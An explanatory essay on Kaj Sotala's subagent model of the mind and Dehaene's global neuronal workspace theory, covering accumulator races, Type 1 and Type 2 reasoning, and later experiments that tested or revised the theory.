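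The suggestion rests on an experiment in which monkeys saw a series of symbols, each of which made either the left or the right target more likely to be correct. The monkeys had learned how strongly each symbol favoured a target, and their LIP neurons tracked the running total. Dehaene credits the rule for such totals to Turing, who devised it for codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The weight of a clue is the logarithm of how many times more probable the clue is if an answer is true than if it is false, and the weights are added together. If one symbol favours the left target by 3 to 1 and the next favours the right by 2 to 1, the total is log 3 − log 2, which gives odds of 3 to 2 for the left.

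### The "human Turing machine"

Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, proposed that accumulators select steps in thinking as well as movements. A decision need not lead to action. The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021) describes it as a provisional commitment, which may be to a new mental process. Sotala presents the proposal as a repeating cycle:

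1. Each item in working memory, such as a sight or a thought, sends evidence to the accumulators for certain production rules.
2. The first accumulator to reach its threshold fires its rule. The rule may move the body, change what is in working memory, bring a stored memory into consciousness or shift attention.
3. The race starts again with the new contents.

Sotala adds that the brain probably assigns credit afterwards. If a rule fired and things went well, the connections that counted as evidence for it grow stronger. He speculates that the bodily sensations people associate with different subagents help the brain work out which one deserves credit.

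In the 2011 proposal, too, accumulators compete to select rules that change what is in memory, so Sotala's outline is faithful to it. The 2013 paper from the same group implements the idea as a simulated network that can count, but its designers set every parameter by hand and left learning for future work. To count from 2 to 6, the network has to fire five rules in turn for each number, which look up the next number, move to it, clear the lookup, refresh the memory of where to stop, and check whether the network has arrived.

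The thresholds also keep errors from building up. The mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that later steps in a long calculation amplify early errors. In the network, each step ends with one definite result, so small fluctuations do not carry over into the next.

The same cycle can multiply 12 by 13. One rule splits the problem into 12 × 10 and 12 × 3. Other rules replace these with 120 and 36, and a final rule adds them to get 156. At each step, a rule is applied only if it is selected before competing rules.

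Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule fires when it reaches 12 points and that memory holds 120 and 36. The addition rule gains 4 points a step, and a rule that brings up the thought of lunch gains 3. After three steps the addition rule has 12 points and the lunch rule has 9, so the person thinks "156". If hunger raises the lunch rule's gain to 6, it reaches 12 in two steps, when the addition rule has only 8, and the person thinks of lunch instead. The addition rule then has to start its count again, and if the 120 has faded in the meantime, the person has to work that out again too.

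The human brain, however, evidently does not delete an intermediate result as soon as it has used it. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* reports that people who have added three numbers find it hard to distinguish the sum of the first two from the numbers in the problem.

### A race compared with a lottery

This mechanism and Sotala's January model give different results, as the example of arithmetic and lunch shows, although he treats them as equivalent. In the January model, each thought's chance of being drawn equals its share of the votes. In the last column of the table, the race is noisy because evidence arrives one point at a time, at random moments but at the same average rates.

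| Support for arithmetic and lunch | Lunch wins the lottery | Lunch wins the race without noise | Lunch wins the race with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 43% | Never | 24% |
| 4 and 6 | 60% | Always | 84% |

If a single point were enough to fire a rule, the noisy race would give the same percentages as the lottery. A higher threshold favours the thought with more support, so weakly supported thoughts intrude less often than they would in the lottery.

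The race model also predicts how long each thought takes to arrive. Doubling the support for both thoughts roughly halves the length of the race but doesn't affect the lottery. The timing of choices in tasks like the moving dots is good evidence for races, but Sotala cites no experiment that measures the timing of spontaneous thoughts. Zylberberg and colleagues suggested looking inside the brain instead. If they are right, activity in some neurons should build up to a threshold before a purely internal step, such as a shift of attention, and memory neurons should jump to a new stable state every 100 to 250 milliseconds on average.

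### Evidence that has to outlast a thought

The 2011 proposal describes a "winner-take-all race", which suggested to Sotala that the counts return to zero whenever the contents of consciousness change. He saw a problem with this. A person choosing a snack recalls one memory after another, and if each new memory reset the counts, the evidence could never accumulate. The 2013 paper supports his reading of the proposal. In its network, the winning rule strongly inhibits the others, and the evidence gathered so far is "for the most part lost".

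Sotala separates decisions into two levels. The lower level chooses thoughts and resets its count of evidence after each choice. The upper level chooses physical actions and keeps its count as thoughts come and go. Evidence can reach the upper level unconsciously, but conscious evidence weighs much more, so the lower level strongly influences what a person does. Sotala acknowledges that the 2011 proposal has no such levels and simply lists movement among the things a rule can trigger.

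The monkeys' running totals offer some support for an upper level, because the count in LIP persisted from one symbol to the next. But the brain could also carry evidence forward on a single level by storing a provisional verdict, such as "chocolate is ahead", in working memory, just as it stores the 120.

Sotala later added a note that another LessWrong writer, Hazard, had suggested the basal ganglia as the place where evidence builds up across thoughts. That would fit Sotala's March post, in which the basal ganglia choose between bids for action. But *Iterative free-energy optimization for recurrent neural networks (INFERNO)* describes another brain-inspired model, in which the basal ganglia store if-then rules that act on working memory in the cortex. That is the job of Sotala's lower level, so it remains unclear which level the basal ganglia belong to.

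### Interruptions and blind spots

Sotala uses the upper level to explain why inner conflicts can feel like a tug-of-war. Suppose someone is considering a risky venture with a friend. Subagent A believes that allies are important and the person has none, while subagent B believes that the friend seems untrustworthy and a betrayal would be terrible. A has 12 points of evidence for joining, B has 15 against, and the person decides once either side leads by 10. All the evidence together leans slightly against the venture, but if A presents its whole case first, its lead passes 10 and the person signs up before B has contributed anything.

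A and B therefore each have a reason to interrupt the other, so the person's attention swings back and forth and they don't reach a decision. Sotala finds that a credible commitment not to decide until both sides have finished lets them take turns, which is also what IFS therapists try to arrange. In the diffusion model's terms, the commitment works like a higher threshold. He cites evidence that bad news attracts attention and that attention gives evidence more weight, which would help explain why B's warnings are so hard to ignore. He knows about the interruptions themselves from introspection and therapy.

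Sotala explains suppressed emotions by credit assignment. Hazard had described a camping trip on which the person in charge of food forgot half of it, leaving only milk for breakfast. Hazard was upset but could do nothing about it in the woods, and so decided to stop feeling upset. This seemed to work, and Hazard felt proud of regulating emotions so well. In Sotala's account, some rule had pushed the feeling out of consciousness, and the relief and pride rewarded that rule. After enough repetitions, the rule fires at the first hint of the emotion, and the person no longer notices anything to suppress. If acting on anger has often led to trouble, a mind can exile an angry subagent in the same way.

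This kind of blind spot can be self-sustaining. Someone who never notices negative emotions may conclude that they handle emotions well, and their satisfaction makes them less likely to consider other explanations. If contrary evidence comes up, a subagent may respond with annoyance, or with indifference if annoyance would look suspicious, and the evidence leaves consciousness before it can affect a decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote many of LessWrong's founding essays, had warned about "cached thoughts", which people accept once and never re-examine. Sotala thinks the problem extends to the processes that decide which thoughts to re-examine, because they also rely on old, unexamined values.

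The idea is hard to test by introspection, because a person with a blind spot and a person with nothing to hide would both say they feel fine. Hazard could recognise the pattern only later.

### Deliberate reasoning as a chain of automatic steps

In September, Sotala applied the cycle to the division of the mind into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined those names, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains that Stanovich and others now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because neither "system" is a single thing.

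The features people associate with each type don't reliably go together either. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) point out that a skilled typist types intentionally but without consciously monitoring the keys. They also discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5). People can't help producing that answer, but they produce it only because they intend to solve the problem.

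Sotala therefore adopts a narrower definition from Evans and Stanovich (2013). Type 2 processing uses working memory to reason about hypothetical situations while keeping them separate from reality, and Type 1 processing is everything else. For example, a person using Type 2 processing can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without believing that the apple has fallen.

Kahneman's example of a System 2 task is 17 × 24. To Sotala, the step 10 × 24 = 240 feels as automatic as 2 + 2 = 4, and the deliberate part is remembering the original problem and passing results from one step to the next. He concludes that Type 2 reasoning is largely a chain of Type 1 steps that pass their results through working memory. To show that he has not picked a convenient case, he goes through the first ten System 2 tasks on Kahneman's list. To count the letter "a" on a page, for example, a person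 keeps their attention on the text, recognises each "a" automatically, and adds one to a total in working memory. He is less sure that searching memory to identify a surprising sound fits this account.

Any step that doesn't use working memory in this way counts as Type 1 by definition, but the claim that the steps can run on their own needs evidence. Sackur and Dehaene's experiment provides some for small sums and comparisons, while Sotala's breakdown of Kahneman's list relies on how the tasks seem to him.

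If Sotala is right, deliberate reasoning is only as good as its steps and the rules that connect them. A person who knows that they tend to answer "How popular will the president be in six months?" by thinking of the president's popularity today can learn a rule for correcting the answer, but they still have to recognise automatically that the rule applies. They could also learn a bad rule, such as replacing "4" with "5" whenever they think of 2 + 2. The psychologist Jonathan Evans, whom Sotala quotes at length, had once blamed biases on Type 1 processing, but by 2012 he considered Type 1 and Type 2 about equally responsible.

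## How the theory and Sotala's use of it have fared since 2019

When Sotala summarised Dehaene's book in January 2019, he expected its "broad strokes" to hold up even if some details did not, partly because most of the experiments belong to cognitive psychology. When researchers repeated a large set of published studies, about 50 per cent of the cognitive psychology results held up, compared with 25 per cent of those from social psychology.

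A rate of 50 per cent is weak support for any single experiment but better support for a claim that rests on several, because four independent experiments would all fail only about 6 per cent of the time. But Dehaene's experiments are not fully independent. Many came from his own laboratory and used the same masking method, so one flaw could affect many of them. The most useful checks are therefore those that other people designed or ran.

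### A test with predictions agreed in advance

The largest of these checks tested the neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory, which defines consciousness as a network's ability to influence itself and places it mainly in the back of the cortex. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 256 people. They used fMRI, which tracks blood flow, on 120 people and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, on 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

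All participants did the same task, watching for a few rare targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, half the pictures came from categories that contained no targets, so the researchers could study pictures that people saw but didn't need for the task. Dehaene and the rival theorists agreed beforehand on the predictions and what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

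| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as the back of the brain | Best in the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | The back showed category and orientation. The prefrontal cortex showed category but little or no orientation. |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity in the back for as long as it stays | A prefrontal burst only when it appeared, and sustained activity at a minority of electrodes in the back |
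| Which areas work together? | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | Neither pattern on the agreed measure, but brief prefrontal links on an exploratory one |

Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second burst the most serious problem for the workspace theory. A person's experience clearly changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, so if the workspace holds the contents of consciousness, something in it should change too. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A looser search found one electrode with a pair, but the pair came earlier than predicted. The method found about ten such pairs in visual areas, so it was able to detect them.

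Defenders of the theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that the experiment had confirmed a non-trivial prediction, that visible pictures set off a brief prefrontal response however long they last, even when they are irrelevant to the task. The defenders also pointed out that every picture was easy to see, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, which is the theory's main subject. Ferrante and colleagues had deliberately chosen clear pictures because a mechanism that consciousness requires should appear when people are plainly conscious of something, and nobody could then blame a failure to find it on a weak signal.

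Dehaene (2026) adds, in the Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, that the second burst was never a core prediction. Under the published protocol, a burst should indeed follow the end of a picture only if the person consciously notices the end. He thinks people probably became aware of each picture for a moment and then thought about something else. But the two sides had also agreed that the absence of the second burst would count against the workspace theory, so Dehaene is now giving less weight to a test he had accepted.

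He and three colleagues, including Lucia Melloni, one of the leaders of the original project, then tested his explanation. Their experiments, reported in *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, use the fact that people respond more slowly to a second task while the first still occupies them. Participants responded to a sound that came just as a picture appeared or disappeared. They responded more slowly when the picture appeared, even if it required no response. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. This is what one would expect if people barely registered the end of the picture, provided that the delay measures conscious access. Someone who thinks that experience continues in the brain's visual areas as long as the picture is present could accept the delays but reject that interpretation.

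Outside readers have been more critical than the defenders. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on how researchers measure consciousness, concludes that neither theory's central prediction held up fully. The next round of tests will use monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

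The missing orientation matters more for Sotala's model than the missing burst. In his posts, an object that enters the workspace becomes available to all the subagents, but here the prefrontal cortex seemed to represent the category "face" without the direction the face was looking. Electrodes there also gave no sign of which particular face or object was shown. This would fit Sotala's speculation that the workspace carries only a pointer to the details. Dehaene instead blames the coarseness of the recordings. His group could tell from prefrontal neurons which of 10 to 15 pictures a monkey was seeing while it simply watched a rapid stream of them.

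The short bursts fit Sotala's model more easily, because his robot's intentions already have to win a new draw at each step. The experiment has no bearing on the votes, since the pictures did not set one goal against another.

### Seeing without having to report

Some of the evidence from Dehaene's book has needed revision. The late activity that Del Cul and colleagues linked to awareness included a brain wave called the P3b. But their participants had to report on every digit, so the wave could have reflected the act of reporting rather than awareness.

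Cohen (2024) and four colleagues repeated the masking method with faces. In some blocks people reported whether they had seen a face, and in others they only watched for a rare green circle. The P3b appeared only when people had to report. A smaller wave over the front and centre of the head, at about 250 to 300 milliseconds, tracked awareness in both conditions. Earlier waves grew with the strength of the stimulus.

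Dehaene now accepts that the P3b is not a universal sign of conscious access. He still finds a threshold in these data, because the size of the earlier wave jumps at the same point as awareness. He also argues that any picture a person consciously sees produces a briefly stable pattern of brain activity. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern only when people had to report. But Dehaene and his co-authors found it without any report when they reanalyzed three older experiments, in a paper they had submitted for publication by February 2026.

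Dehaene's lecture also describes better evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to seeing rather than only registering the result. In 2009 his group tested 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. The patients could see a digit only with a longer delay before the mask than healthy people needed, and this delay increased with damage towards the front of the region. They could still see digits, so the damaged tissue helps with conscious access but is not essential to it.

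These revisions fit Sotala's prediction that the theory's broad strokes would hold up better than its details. Experiments in which participants don't report what they perceive still show a threshold for awareness, but not its best-known marker. Sotala's account of subagents requires only the threshold and the sharing of information that follows, whichever brain wave marks the threshold.

### Learning from cues that people do not see

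Sotala's argument that the mind needs a shared workspace relies on unconscious processing being limited. Otherwise subagents could settle everything unconsciously. One limit concerns learning, and the standard experiment is Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. Twenty people saw masked symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds. Each time, they chose between a safe response and a risky one that could win or lose money, depending on the symbol. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, but when tested on whether they could tell the symbols apart, they scored only 48 per cent, about chance.

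Later attempts had conflicting results. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found the effect again, but it disappeared when something briefly drew people's attention away from the place where the symbol appeared. Skora and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, came to the opposite conclusion from the original study.

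One possible reason for the disagreement is that people sometimes glimpse a masked symbol. If they chose perfectly whenever they glimpsed one and guessed on the other trials, glimpses on about a quarter of the trials would produce 63 per cent. The 48 per cent on the visibility check counts against this, but a separate check may not detect glimpses that occur during the game.

There is firmer evidence that unseen cues can trigger responses people have already learned. The review *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes experiments in which people squeezed a grip harder when an unseen picture showed a larger sum of money. They had been told that squeezing harder would win them more, so the experiments do not show that they could have learned this unconsciously. In *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues (2020) found that a visible cue drew people towards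 the particular reward they associated with it, while an unseen cue drew them only towards rewards of a similar kind.

In Sotala's model, subagents learn which mental objects to put into the workspace from what they have received through it. They would have to learn this way, at least for this sort of learning, if people cannot learn from unseen cues. If people can, a subagent could pick up a habit from events that never entered consciousness, and the robot's managers would have a second source of information. Neither outcome would weaken his model much, because an effect of 63 per cent is small enough to fit his view that unconscious influences are weak.

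### Memory across a gap

The second limit is that unconscious information fades too quickly to connect events separated in time. The classic evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning, in which a person repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, until they start to blink at the tone. If the tone continues until the puff arrives, people learn to blink even if they never notice that the tone predicts the puff. Robert Clark and Larry Squire found in 1998 that when a short silence separated the two, only people who had noticed this learned to blink.

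But everyone in these experiments heard the tone. The people who failed to learn were unaware only of its relationship to the puff. Testing whether the brain can retain something a person never saw requires a different experiment, which several groups have now done.

Dehaene reviews the results in *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail* (2026). In 2011 David Soto and colleagues reported that people could use information from an unseen stimulus several seconds later. Dehaene's group followed up in 2017 with an experiment in which they flashed a small dot at one of 24 positions, masked it, and asked people 2.5 to 4 seconds later where it had been. People who said they had seen nothing still did better than chance, even when they were also holding five digits in memory.

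The group considered two ways the memory might have been conscious after all. People might have seen the dot and wrongly said they hadn't, or they might have guessed its position at once and consciously remembered the guess. Either way, brain activity during the wait should have resembled that on trials when people did see the dot, with a lasting drop in a rhythm known as beta. The group found no such drop on trials when people said they hadn't seen the dot, even when they gave the right answer.

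Dehaene attributes the memory to temporary changes in the connections between neurons, which mean that the neurons can fall silent and still produce the same pattern when reactivated. Matthew Panichello and colleagues published recordings from monkeys in 2024 that support this for memories in general. While a monkey remembered a location, the activity of its prefrontal neurons alternated between periods when it encoded the location and periods when it did not, and the connections between neurons varied with the remembered location.

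Dehaene has therefore conceded that the brain can keep a trace of an unseen stimulus for seconds. He defends a narrower claim, that nobody can manipulate a dormant memory without making it active. To test this, his group asked people to report where the dot would be if it moved 120 degrees around a circle. People did better than chance even when they had not seen the dot. But as soon as they learned which way to rotate it, the beta rhythm dropped sharply, as it did when they had seen the dot. Dehaene interprets the drop as a sign that they were consciously trying to recover the dot's position and rotate it.

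His interpretation depends on treating the beta rhythm as a sign of consciousness. The participants were certainly conscious of trying to do the task, and they may have been conscious of a position that they believed was a guess. The experiment does not show that they became aware of the original dot, and Dehaene's theory does not require that they did.

These findings matter for Sotala's work because he often treats working memory as much the same thing as consciousness. On Dehaene's current account, even an item a person saw clearly may spend part of the wait in a dormant, unconscious state. This resembles the separate memory stores Sotala proposed in 2019. His two-level account of decisions also needs evidence to carry over from one thought to the next. Dormant memories could do this, but nobody has tested them in that role.

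The brain can also combine more unseen information than Dehaene once expected. In *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient*, another lecture from 2026, he describes an experiment by Simon van Gaal and colleagues that used phrases such as "happy war". The brain reacts to the mismatch between the words, and an unseen "not" or "very" in front of them changes the reaction. But the brain doesn't seem able to combine whole sentences this way. In a study by Kimihiro Nakamura and colleagues, an unseen noun such as "dog" affected the brain's response to a visible verb such as "boils" only if the words were next to each other or one word apart.

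Subagents may therefore be able to assemble a short phrase without the workspace. This does not mean they can carry out a chain of deliberate steps without it, like the one in Sotala's account of arithmetic. Dehaene still believes that such chains require consciousness.

### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

In his 2026 book draft *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. In a chapter he posted in January 2026, *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, he also describes a split among its supporters. Dehaene holds that a content either ignites and reaches all the available processes or does not become conscious. Daniel Dennett holds that consciousness is more like fame. In his view, a content can influence some processes and not others, and there is no single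 workspace for it to enter.

Dehaene's side is supported by ratings from masking and attentional blink experiments, which cluster at "seen" and "not seen" with little in between. In a lecture on 6 March, Dehaene (2026) pointed out that certain late brain waves in the attentional blink split into the same two groups.

He also presented unpublished recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, made with Liping Wang's laboratory. The animals had to remember two locations, each flashed for 17 milliseconds and then masked. One group of activity patterns grew steadily with the flash's contrast, while a second group, which held the locations in memory, responded fully or not at all. When a monkey made a mistake, activity representing the location it wrongly chose had already been slightly raised before the flash. On trials with no flash, such activity could enter memory by itself, and the monkey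 may have "hallucinated" a location.

This looks much like Sotala's picture, in which contents compete for entry to the workspace and an early advantage decides a close contest. However, Dehaene leaves open whether the first, graded stage is unconscious or a fleeting and uncertain experience. If it is an experience, some awareness comes in degrees and only memory is all or nothing.

Schwitzgebel gives some examples that favour Dennett. Certain illusions make one of two equal-sized objects look smaller, but people open their fingers equally wide when they reach for each. Either the information that guides the hand has not reached the part of the mind that judges size, or the information behind the judgement has not reached the part that guides the hand. A defender of Dehaene can reply that the theory allows unconscious processes to exchange some information directly, or that people describe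 brief and subtle experiences badly. Those replies are reasonable, but they make the all-or-nothing view harder to refute.

Sotala's lottery fits Dehaene's view in this dispute, because whatever wins a draw reaches all the subagents. If Dennett is right, an object could reach the subagent that guards against burns but not the one that plans dinner. Some subagents could then form groups that share information the others lack, and the robot's alliances would no longer have to arise blindly from the results of repeated votes. The idea of competing subagents would survive, since Dennett also describes a crowd of competing processes.

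Schwitzgebel also questions whether everything conscious is in the workspace and whether everything in the workspace is conscious. People may constantly feel their feet in their shoes, or they may feel them only when they check, just as a refrigerator light is on whenever someone opens the door to look. Susan Blackmore's doubt about the stream of consciousness raised the same difficulty for Sotala. In the opposite case, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues shapes a whole talk without coming to mind from moment to moment. Sotala would probably call that wish a subagent, and his subagents do not have to be conscious. But he needs to explain how the wish affects so much of what the speaker does without putting a mental object into the workspace each time.

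### Later uses of the workspace idea

Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain and AI safety, first heard of the theory from Sotala's summary. He came to prefer the account in Michael Graziano's book *Rethinking Consciousness*, but his explanation of that account centres on the neuronal workspace.

In his 2024 series *Intuitive Self-Models*, Byrnes keeps the idea that the cortex handles one thought at a time but changes what "awareness" refers to. The brain learns to predict itself as well as the world, and awareness is one of the concepts it develops to do so, a sort of container that a thought can be in or out of. The concept roughly tracks what the cortex is doing, but it is part of the brain's model of itself, which can differ between people. Byrnes uses this to explain trance, hearing voices and the changes that some meditators report. Sotala had already used the self-narrative agent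 to explain the sense of being a single self in a similar way. Byrnes extends the point to awareness, which makes introspection a less reliable guide to what the workspace contains.

Sotala returned to the subject in December 2023 with a post about multi-agent minds and AI takeover. Part of the discussion was about the narrow channel that subagents share, and whether a far more intelligent mind would still be made of subagents. One reader suggested that subagents with little bandwidth could coordinate through an internal prediction market, betting on which action is best or what will happen in the next five seconds. Sotala replied that, according to some theories, the brain has a similar bidding process, in which the subagents that predict best gain influence, and he added that a mind with such a market would still have subagents.
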